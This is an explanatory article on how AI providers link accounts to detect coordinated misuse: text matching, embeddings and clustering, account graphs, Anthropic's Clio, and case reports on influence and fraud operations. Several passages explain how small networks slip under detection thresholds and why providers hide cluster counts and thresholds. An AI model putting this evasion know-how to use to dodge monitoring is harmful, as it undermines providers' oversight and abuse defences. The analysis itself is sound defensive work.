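# How AI providers detect coordinated misuse across accounts, and what it costs in privacy

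## Why providers compare requests across accounts

Coordinated misuse of an AI model occurs when one actor or network uses several accounts, keys or sessions for a purpose forbidden by the provider, the company that sells access to the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Spammers, fraud rings, propaganda operations and unauthorised resellers all have reasons to spread their work over many accounts, because a provider limits how much one customer may send and a network of fifty accounts survives the loss of one. Providers therefore look for linkage, meaning evidence that two accounts belong to the same actor. This search can wrongly link innocent people who behave alike, and abusers change their habits once they learn what gives them away. Comparing requests also requires the provider to process those of everybody else.

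### What a provider sees

Many requests reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's software to the provider's servers. The provider has the prompt and the output at least until it finishes answering, and it knows whose credentials came with the request. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each request carries an API key or a short-lived token, and each response carries a unique request ID and the ID of the organisation that owns the key. Customers can divide their account into workspaces, each with its own ID. OpenAI uses much the same fields, with projects in place of workspaces.

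Requests also come with metadata, which is data about the request other than its text, such as the time, network address, account, payment and client software. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the data the company receives automatically from users, including device type, operating system, browser, internet provider, time zone and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Separate agreements cover commercial customers. In practice, their requests also carry less metadata, because an API request usually comes from the customer's server rather than the phone of the person typing.

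This makes an account a poor proxy for a person. A homework app may send requests from a hundred thousand pupils through one key. The provider needs the app's help to tell them apart, so OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but doesn't require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled username or email address that stays the same for each user without revealing who they are. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an intermediary can pass such an ID on to OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic. At OpenRouter, another intermediary, requests without a user ID appear to the provider to come from a single user, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account. OpenAI may likewise suspend a whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity requests if the organisation hasn't set up identifiers for its users.

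A provider also sees only part of the misuse. Amazon and Google each operate services that sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic runs its own. An abuser with accounts on several platforms may leave some of the evidence with each company.

### What one conversation leaves out

Fifty accounts might each send requests such as "Write a friendly sixty-word review of a kettle, in the voice of a retired teacher who had doubts about the price." A shop owner might legitimately want such a review as sample text for a new website, or a marketing student might need one for an exercise. A classifier, a model that scores text for harm, would find nothing in these requests because the text itself is harmless.

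A provider can see the deception only by comparing the fifty accounts. They all use the same prompt template, a fixed sentence in which only the product and the invented customer change. They work through the same list of products, and each sends twenty requests a day, which makes a thousand reviews a day from customers who don't exist. A stricter classifier wouldn't help, because one strict enough to flag a single kettle review would also flag every honest request for one.

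Counting bad requests per customer doesn't help either. OpenAI sorts requests to its newer models by risk and cuts off an organisation that keeps crossing the high thresholds, usually seven days after a warning. This works against a customer who keeps asking alarming questions, but not against the review network, which never asks one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this kind, in which Anthropic removed a network of accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Microsoft, too, analyses customers' patterns of use as well as the content of single prompts.

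A detector that judges a request together with earlier ones, called a stateful monitor, can only use data the provider has kept. Retention terms differ considerably between products and customers.

### Three ways to group requests and accounts

Matching the text of requests takes the least computation. To find exact copies, a computer reduces each prompt to a short fingerprint and looks for duplicates. For near copies, a common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two prompts each have twenty different words and share seventeen of them, they contain twenty-three different words in total, so their similarity is 17/23, or about 0.74. Unrelated prompts share little beyond common words such as "the" and "a", so their similarity is much lower.

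Text matching lets a reviewer see at once why two requests were grouped. It would catch the review network in its crudest form, but it would miss the same request reworded or translated. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of the networks Anthropic removed used formats that simple string matching would not have caught. Text matching also groups innocent users, such as thirty pupils who paste the same assignment, a sales team that uses one company script, or strangers who copy a popular prompt from the same website. A text matcher cannot distinguish this similar behaviour among innocent users, called benign coordination, from coordinated misuse.

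Embeddings get past the wording. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. "A cheerful review of a kettle" and "an upbeat customer comment on an electric water boiler" have few words in common but end up as neighbours. What remains is to find the crowds among millions of such points, and the standard algorithm is k-means:

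1. The analyst chooses k, the number of groups.
2. The algorithm places k centres among the points.
3. It assigns every point to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the average of its points, then goes back to step 3, until nothing changes.

For example, the procedure can sort the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line into two groups (k = 2), with centres that start at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point 1 goes to the first centre and the other three go to the second, which moves to their average, 7. The point 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the groups settle as {1, 2} and {9, 10}. The procedure is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions or more.

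But if we add a stray point at 30, k-means run from the same start groups it with 9 and 10, because it must assign every point to a cluster. A small, unusual network can therefore be hidden in a large, ordinary cluster. Tamkin and colleagues concede that their own combination of embeddings and k-means can group rare topics badly and can't be used to find a single case of extreme misuse. Some other algorithms avoid part of this problem. HDBSCAN, for example, looks for dense groups, treats stragglers as noise and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. With any algorithm, though, closeness in meaning isn't evidence of common control, since a tight cluster of kettle reviews contains both the fifty accounts and the honest shopkeepers who sell kettles.

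Account graphs link accounts that share a payment card, phone number, device or network address, and ignore the text of requests. The most detailed recent description comes from work on payment fraud. Liu (2025), in *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation*, separates hard links, such as cards, phone numbers, bank accounts and national IDs, from soft links, such as devices, browser cookies and IP addresses. The method first merges all accounts connected by hard links. It then adds up the soft links between the merged groups, turns the resulting graph into embeddings and clusters them with HDBSCAN. On 25 million accounts from a payment platform, the merging left 7.7 million groups, of which 68% were single accounts and the largest had 847. The full method caught about twice as much of the known fraud as hard links alone. Liu calls the precision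 high but gives no figure, so it's hard to tell how many more customers were wrongly suspected as a result.

Graphs can group unrelated people through chains of shared details. Suppose a mother pays for her son's account with her card, and the son shares a phone number with a flatmate. The merging step puts the mother and the flatmate in one group, although they share no details and may never have met. Liu acknowledges that families share phones, and that public Wi-Fi, internet cafés and workplaces create soft links between strangers. Graphs can also miss abuse when an abuser has no visible ties to anyone, when a ring breaks into fragments too small to count, or when a ring shares its devices with many honest people and blends in with them.

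An AI provider can run all three methods and check whether their results agree. Fifty accounts that share a template, a topic and a payment card are much more suspicious than fifty that share only a topic. How much more suspicious depends on whether the signals are independent. This matters because abuse is rare, so even a low false-positive rate can flag more innocent accounts than abusive ones.

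### What social networks learned first

Facebook faced a version of this problem years before companies sold access to AI models. Businesses were buying fake "Likes" for their Pages, and Facebook wanted to remove them, but it had no way to know whether any individual Like was honest. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu et al., 2013) therefore defines suspicious behavior at the level of the group. A set of users acts in lockstep if at least *n* of them Like the same *m* Pages, and for each Page their Likes fall within one time window. The paper uses twenty accounts, five Pages and one week as an illustration, because Facebook kept its real settings secret. A network that stays below such thresholds can keep operating, but only slowly, so the rule limits how fast the group can add Likes even when it catches nobody.

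Staff examined 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and found that all of them came from deceit, but only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen credentials or trickery. The accounts had been grouped correctly, but in most clusters they belonged to real people whose browsers or logins someone else was using. Facebook's response suited this reasonably well. It removed part of each user's Likes from the past month and stopped the user from Liking Pages for the next month. If a thief steals an API key from an AI provider's customer, the customer's account can likewise become part of an abusive network, and banning its owner punishes the wrong person.

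A year later, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to logins, photo uploads, app installations and Instagram follows. Its system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they involve the same object, such as an IP address or a Page, within a set time, such as an hour. It computes the Jaccard similarity of two users' actions over about a week, links users who score above a threshold, and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged more than 99% of the flagged accounts malicious. For each type of action where a comparison was possible, Facebook's existing defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts.

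These results are probably the best evidence that group detection can work at scale. But the precision figure comes from the company's own reviewers, and precision doesn't measure how many networks the system missed. Some IP addresses served more than 100,000 Facebook users in a single day, so a shared address was weak evidence on its own. Cao and colleagues discarded every cluster of fewer than 200 accounts because almost all members of larger clusters turned out to be malicious, but that cutoff would have excluded the fifty-account review network.

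This experience applies only partly to AI models. Beutel and colleagues attribute the rarity of false positives to the large number of Pages, which makes strangers unlikely to Like the same handful in the same week. Innocent users are more likely to send similar prompts. Students working on the same assignment will send nearly identical requests within the same hour, from the same school network, and may do so every week of term. Mathematical work on whether any detector can tell such a class from a network of coordinated accounts by its queries alone has produced some discouraging results.

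### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusive networks. Its detector flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the 999,000 innocent ones, which is its false positive rate. It therefore flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

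$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

When abuse is rare, *f* decides nearly everything. A perfect catch rate would raise the 8% only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

SynchroTrap's false positive rate must have been well beyond the last row of the table. If 1% of the two million accounts it flagged were innocent, it wrongly flagged about 20,000 of the more than 600 million people who used Facebook daily, a false positive rate of roughly 0.003%. Facebook achieved this by looking only for large groups of accounts that acted in sync over a sustained period, so it missed smaller groups.

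A provider that can't ignore small networks has to add evidence instead. If half of the abusive accounts share a payment card or device with another flagged account, and only 1% of the wrongly flagged ones do, then keeping only the accounts with both signals leaves 450 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so more than four in five are right. This calculation treats the signals as independent, which may be fair for random errors but isn't for a school class. Pupils who share an assignment also share the network, the timetable and perhaps the school's licence, so the second signal repeats the first one's mistake. These wrong flags also come thirty at a time, which an average error rate doesn't show.

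A cluster shows only that accounts resemble each other, so someone still has to find out why. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic doesn't act automatically on clusters alone, and Liu's payment platform sends them to analysts instead of closing accounts. In the kettle case, a reviewer would want to know who pays for the fifty accounts, whether the reviews have appeared online under different names, and whether a course or company explains the common template. At ten minutes per account, the 10,890 flags in the example would take about 1,800 hours to review, close to a working year for one person. Reviewers would spend much of that time reading private conversations, and more than nine in ten of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

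## What providers disclose about their detection systems

Anthropic built a system called Clio partly so that its staff could find patterns of use without reading millions of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues' December 2024 paper on Clio is still the fullest public description of how an AI provider groups its users' requests. A model reads the conversations and summarises them, software sorts the summaries into clusters, and staff begin their review with the clusters. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon publish much less, mostly product documentation that names the stages of monitoring but gives no figures for how well they work.

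### How Clio groups conversations

Clio takes a sample of conversations, which staff can first narrow down by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each one. The rest takes five steps:

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code counts the turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions such as what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences and without names.
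2. An embedding model turns each of these short answers into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means sorts them into clusters, sometimes many thousands.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 random summaries inside the cluster and 50 that lie just outside it, so that the description fits this cluster and not its neighbours.
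4. The same model proposes broader categories, assigns the clusters to them, and repeats this until only a short list remains at the top.
5. Staff browse the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by size, growth or safety score, and open any that look odd.

Step 2 compares the summaries rather than the users' own words, so it loses some of the best evidence of a shared template. In the kettle example, Clio might summarise all fifty accounts' requests as "write a short positive review of a kettle", leaving out the retired teacher and the sixty-word limit. An honest shopkeeper's request would get the same summary.

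Changing the question in step 1 may help. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio can ask about a user's prompting style instead of the topic, and this changes which conversations end up close together. Asking about style might separate the fifty accounts from the shopkeepers, though the paper doesn't test this.

### How well it sorts, and what it costs

To test the whole pipeline, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic chat transcripts in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each one to a category. This placed 94% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful topics, accuracy dropped to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test data, because Claude was evasive when writing harmful conversations and some of the 18 harmful categories overlapped.

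Both scores measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, which is different from finding a coordinated network. The paper reports no test in which staff planted such a network in ordinary traffic and checked whether Clio found it.

Staff also checked parts of the pipeline by hand on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. That is a good result for research on how people use Claude, but it is more of a concern for enforcement, because a suspicious cluster of 1,000 conversations would contain about 30 that Clio had put there by mistake.

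Anthropic estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, based on the prices of the two models at the time and about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations accounts for $45 of that. At the same rate, ten million conversations would cost about $4,900, so the price of computing hardly limits this kind of monitoring for short chats. Paying people to investigate the clusters costs much more.

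### Four layers of privacy

Clio has four safeguards against private details reaching the staff who browse the clusters:

- The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave private information out.
- Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
- The model that describes clusters has the same instructions about private information.
- A last model reads the descriptions and removes every cluster that still reveals something private.

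Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model acting as an auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had judged 98% of a difficult set of test examples correctly. The test used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't cover a user who deliberately tries to push private details through the layers. The layers also lack the kind of mathematical guarantee that differential privacy offers, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

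### What changes when Anthropic looks for abuse

These results apply to Clio as a research tool. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Abuse would be hard to find otherwise. A minimum number of accounts per cluster would hide a reseller who uses only three, and an audit that removes identifying details might remove the name of the company a fraud ring is impersonating.

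The paper's findings all come from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's chatbot, but for safety investigations the company also runs Clio on part of the traffic from its own API. It excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs.

Anthropic uses rules for its staff in place of the missing layers. Only a few authorised staff can see the results of safety runs. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team review it by hand in a secure environment. Anthropic also takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

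These rules are sensible, but outsiders have to trust that Anthropic follows them. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many conversations staff opened, or how often a suspicious cluster turned out to be innocent. The promise about automatic action describes only what Anthropic did in 2024, and it doesn't rule out an automatic ban based on a cluster combined with some other signal.

Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 US elections shows how such a search can involve many innocent people. A model first picked out conversations from a sample that related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, "even if only loosely", and Clio then clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as people asking how the political system works. Some led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic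 removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is legal but breaks Anthropic's policies.

### What Clio found in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse in which Clio gave investigators their lead. One was the search-engine spam network described earlier.

In another case, many accounts used an identical and complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't generally ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated, so the decision depended on the accounts really being linked. Anthropic investigated further before removing them, but it hasn't disclosed how it ruled out the possibility that strangers had copied a popular prompt.

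In the last case, Clio showed a large amount of suspicious traffic from several accounts, and investigators concluded that the account owners were reselling access to Claude without permission.

The paper doesn't give the number of accounts in any of the three networks or the number of other clusters that staff investigated and dismissed. The cases therefore show that the method can find networks that no single conversation would reveal, but not how often it does so or how many innocent users it brings under suspicion.

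Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. Staff had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed helped staff find mistakes by the classifiers.

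Some of these clusters consisted of innocent people. The classifiers often flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track people. They also flagged programmers with questions close to security or networking, people choosing a profile picture, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes.

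This comparison treated Claude's rating as the correct answer. Claude's ratings matched human ratings fairly well on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but the comparison could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared. The wrong flags fell on whole groups of similar people, so if a provider counts flags per account, someone who spends a week applying for jobs could look like a repeat offender.

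### Summaries of one account's history

Clio analyzes activity across many users and reveals little about any one of them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed for the opposite task. The company had just released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and a single action often doesn't show what a user is trying to do. Someone who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

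Hierarchical summarisation has two rounds. First, a model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the language. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, so this round can cost far more per interaction than Clio's estimate for short chats. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report sorts possible harms into tiers and cites typical interactions as evidence.

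A report's tier determines whether it goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer starts with the report and, if it seems to show a violation, reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because a model that has misread a user would probably cite the interactions that support its mistake.

Human raters judged 96% of the first-round summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for assessing harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable". They compared the harm ratings with reviewers' decisions but don't publish the results. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't precisely cover them. Apart from activity by people testing the system, the worst behaviour it found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

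The method can miss a network that spreads its work across many accounts. A report on one of the fifty kettle accounts would describe someone who writes twenty product reviews a day and might run a small copywriting business. A report on all fifty together would be strong evidence of misuse, but somebody has to link the accounts before a model can write it. Clio could suggest such a link, so the two systems complement each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) confirms that investigators used both, along with classifiers, to detect and ban the accounts in its published cases, but it doesn't specify what each method contributed.

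### From a lead to a ban

The company's current account of its investigations, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, lists six stages:

1. Detect: find concerning activity.
2. Investigate: establish what the actor was doing, and how.
3. Attribute: work out who is behind it, where the evidence allows.
4. Disrupt: ban the accounts involved.
5. Strengthen: use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.
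6. Share: pass on relevant findings to governments, partner organisations and the public.

Leads for the first stage come from Anthropic's detection tools and enforcement staff, and from intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the company discovered a large set of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers through public reporting, then found more through private exchanges with other organisations. A published ban is therefore weak evidence that a provider's own monitoring works, unless the provider explains where the lead came from.

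In the fifth stage, providers use one discovered case to search for others like it. After a data extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and another new detection method, and it shared technical indicators with partners. This helps detect abusers who return with new accounts but behave as they did before. It also means that what the detectors look for depends partly on who has already been caught.

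### OpenAI's checks on organisations and end users

OpenAI's developer documentation says that automatic checks on its API can lead to warnings and loss of access for organisations that keep sending high-risk requests. It also describes two measures for individual end users. The milder one delays an answer while further checks run, and the user sees none of it if those checks fail. The harsher one blocks an end user's safety identifier when OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, which the documentation currently limits to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrongly blocked person has no obvious remedy.

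These identifiers separate the users of one app well, but they are less useful for linking accounts across apps. Each customer creates its own, so the same person will usually have a different identifier in every app. Intermediaries can also change the identifier. OpenRouter, for example, uses a customer's user ID to generate a new, scrambled one before it sends the request on. As a result, OpenAI can't easily follow a person from one app to the next, which protects privacy but also helps abusers who use several apps.

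OpenAI leaves part of the work of linking accounts to its customers, asking them to make sure that blocked users can't simply open a new account. In its general advice to developers, it recommends that users log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. A small app may lack both the data and the staff to recognise a returning abuser, and an app that asks for ID collects far more personal information than a scrambled email address.

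OpenAI also employs investigators who trace networks of accounts. It describes their work in its published case reports and the automatic system in its developer documentation.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own monitoring there. Classifiers first label prompts and outputs by category of harm and severity. In a stage called "abuse pattern capture", algorithms and heuristics then use these labels, among other inputs, to look for signs of abuse in a customer's pattern of use. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Microsoft says AI models do the review by default, and human reviewers join in where necessary.

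The order matters for privacy because software checks everyone's traffic, a model checks only samples from suspicious customers, and a person sees only part of those samples. It is unclear whether the pattern stage compares customers with one another. Microsoft separates the data for human review by customer, and reviewers retrieve single requests by ID, which suits investigating one customer better than searching for a network. Microsoft also offers customers a report on their own potentially abusive end users, but the report depends on the user information customers send.

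Google's monitoring depends on the product and the model. On the Gemini API, Google scans requests automatically and may refer a project to staff if the project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Google can then email the customer, limit or suspend access or, as a last resort, close the account. Customers can appeal suspensions and closures. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google may log prompts after a classifier detects something suspicious.

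Google applies stricter rules to what it calls Google Frontier Models, currently a single version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. For these models, Google may log all prompts and responses and process them automatically "to create anonymized shingles and analyze usage patterns". Google added this passage to the document between late August and late November 2026.

Shingles are short overlapping pieces of a text, and comparing them is a standard way to find near copies. "Write an upbeat review of this kettle" contains five three-word shingles, from "write an upbeat" to "of this kettle". Replacing "kettle" with "toaster" changes only the last one. The two prompts then share four of six distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. Prompts written from the same template therefore score as similar even when the details differ.

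Google doesn't explain how long its shingles (pieces of text) are, what it compares them with, or what makes them anonymous. Cutting up a text doesn't remove names, so Google presumably scrambles or filters the pieces. Still, Google's mention of shingles is the clearest sign in the three cloud companies' documents of a technique suited to finding shared templates. If Google compares shingles across customers, it could detect a network of accounts without anybody reading a prompt.

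According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, normally gives its operators no access to customers' data on its managed service Bedrock, with exceptions for certain models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged and later analyses it automatically. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for abuse detection, except that of some customers with a temporary exemption, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag.

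The difference matters for coordinated misuse because the kettle network never sends a request that a classifier would flag. AWS would therefore have none of the network's requests to compare afterwards under the OpenAI arrangement, but would have all of them, along with everyone else's, under the Fable arrangement.

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers models that customers build from Amazon's own. AWS uses no human review for these models. Classifiers sort the content by type of harm, and the system then looks for patterns in the results. Customers get more privacy without human review, but a system that relies on harm scores has little evidence for detecting a network whose requests all score as harmless. It will find people who repeatedly ask for harmful things.

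The cloud companies also differ on whether the model's developer can see the traffic. Google Cloud customers must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring to use Claude Fable 5, whereas AWS doesn't share its stored Fable traffic with Anthropic. Microsoft likewise doesn't share Azure prompts with OpenAI. If a network of accounts used Fable through both Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API, Anthropic could in principle compare the traffic from the two services. If the network used AWS instead of Google Cloud, neither Anthropic nor AWS could make that comparison from its own records.

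### What they have in common, and what stays secret

The table sets out what the companies disclose about each part of their monitoring.

| Provider | Text analysis | Metadata and account data | Automation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, clusters of summaries, reports on single accounts | Language, number of turns, accounts in a cluster | Models summarise, group and rank; no action on clusters alone | Authorised staff read suspicious conversations; investigators trace actors |
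| OpenAI | Risk classifier for each request | Organisation, end-user identifier, repeated violations | Warnings, delays, blocks | Few details outside case reports |
| Microsoft | Harm classifiers; AI models review samples | Customer's pattern of use; end-user data if the customer sends it | Heuristics select samples; AI review by default | Where necessary |
| Google | Safety classifiers; shingles for one Gemini model | Patterns of use, activity by project | Scanning and pattern analysis | Staff may assess flagged prompts; some customers exempt |
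| AWS | Classifiers | Few details | Later analysis of stored traffic | Possible for flagged Claude Fable traffic; none for Nova Forge models |

All five companies use classifiers, but only Anthropic describes in any detail how it compares the text of different users' requests. The biggest gap in the disclosures is the use of metadata, such as payment details and network addresses. None of these documents describes an account graph, which links accounts that share such details, although payment companies and social networks have linked accounts this way for years and AI providers hold much of the same data. At least one AI provider probably does this too, but outsiders can't tell which shared details it would treat as a link, or how it would treat a family with one card or a university with one network address.

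In much of their documentation, providers also reserve the right to do something without saying how often they do it. Google says it "may" log prompts, and AWS says it "may" use automated detection.

Providers have good reason to keep some details secret. Anthropic withholds the number of clusters that Clio uses, because an abuser could use it to work out how much traffic a network can send before it forms its own cluster. Sumers and colleagues keep the exact instructions to their summarising model private to make it harder to attack. OpenAI doesn't disclose its risk thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't list its heuristics. Facebook also kept its real settings for CopyCatch secret.

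Providers have a much weaker case for keeping error rates secret. None of the five companies discloses what share of its flags are wrong or how many innocent accounts its staff examine. Facebook's work on SynchroTrap included a precision figure, and it's hard to see how an abuser could have exploited it. Publishing the catch rate is riskier, because a breakdown by network size would show abusers how small to keep their networks to avoid detection.

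A provider may not know what share of coordinated networks it detects. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove the absence of abuse, and nobody has a list of the networks that every detector missed. A company could estimate the share by having a trusted team run harmless imitation networks on its service and counting how many its detectors find. It could estimate its false positive rate in the same way by simulating innocent groups that look coordinated, such as a school class.

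## Case reports on influence, fraud and hacking operations

Providers do not publish their error rates, so the best public evidence of how they link accounts comes from disruption reports, in which a provider describes misuse it found and the accounts it banned. Ideally, the provider would explain what first drew its attention, what tied the accounts together, what evidence came from elsewhere, how sure it is of who was responsible, and what it did about them. Few reports cover all of this. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. Outsiders can use such reports to judge the evidence in a particular case, but not to estimate how many networks go unnoticed.

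### Two clusters from China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China and wrote material for fake social media accounts. Users in one cluster, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Users in the other, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to either cluster, or how many accounts each contained.

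In both clusters, users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. Neither habit is strong evidence of an influence operation. A student in Shanghai who wants help with English homework also needs a VPN and breaks OpenAI's regional rules by using one. Far fewer people also ask for political comments in the voice of an American voter, so the combination is stronger evidence.

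The Tech and Tariffs users also repeatedly used the vocabulary of China's public security system. They asked for public opinion risk assessments of protests, petitioners and incidents involving the police. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. This vocabulary suggests a line of work, though a scholar of Chinese policing might use much of it too, and OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the operators belonged to.

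The users often asked for comments in bulk, specifying the quantity, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. As with the kettle reviews, only the request shows that one writer wants to sound like many. But marketing agencies make similar requests. Anthropic found one person in Kenya who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly fifty, and who used the same template word for word to promote retail brands.

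The operators' documents revealed much more. Data Center Bandwagon users used ChatGPT to draft and polish their work reports, and they uploaded a report on their plans to influence public opinion with accounts that social networks wouldn't detect. OpenAI judged that they were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, though it doesn't say which evidence supports each part of that judgement.

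A harm classifier might well pass a request to edit a work report, since this is one of the most ordinary things people do with ChatGPT. To find evidence of an operation in such reports, the provider has to read documents for their meaning, and honest employees upload confidential documents of the same kind every day.

OpenAI also found the generated comments and images on X, where a set of likely fake accounts had posted them. A matching post connects a ChatGPT user's output to a deceptive account, which similar prompts alone can't do. Outsiders can also see the posts, so they can check some of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI banned both clusters, neither of which seems to have reached many real people.

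### How much overlap is enough

OpenAI identified another set of likely fake accounts on X, which had been complaining since late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says the claims were false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no prompts to compare and relied on the accounts' behaviour. They repeatedly reposted the Tech and Tariffs accounts. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.

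OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted that post and judged them all inauthentic. The check mattered because the timing would have been weak evidence if hundreds of ordinary people had quoted the post too. The accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently. OpenAI concluded that both sets likely belonged to one network.

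OpenAI was more careful about a link to an older operation. An account in the Tech and Tariffs network had posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had earlier been shared by fake accounts from "Nine-emdash Line", an operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" and kept the two cases separate. This seems right, since the two teams could have received the images from the same employer or copied them from the same website without any contact. OpenAI also noted that Data Center Bandwagon users had asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident who was a target in one of its previous cases. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Li is well known, so several groups could have targeted him independently.

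Anthropic suspects that several groups of data thieves are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. Each group had its own tools and workflows, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. Extortionists tend to have similar objectives, so this is weak evidence of a common organisation. Anthropic may have had better evidence, but it didn't publish its comparison of the groups.

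The people behind an operation aimed at Iranians shared an AI agent built on Claude, with files of standing instructions that listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found the same instructions in every workspace, although the people didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. It linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front. It couldn't verify how much central control there was.

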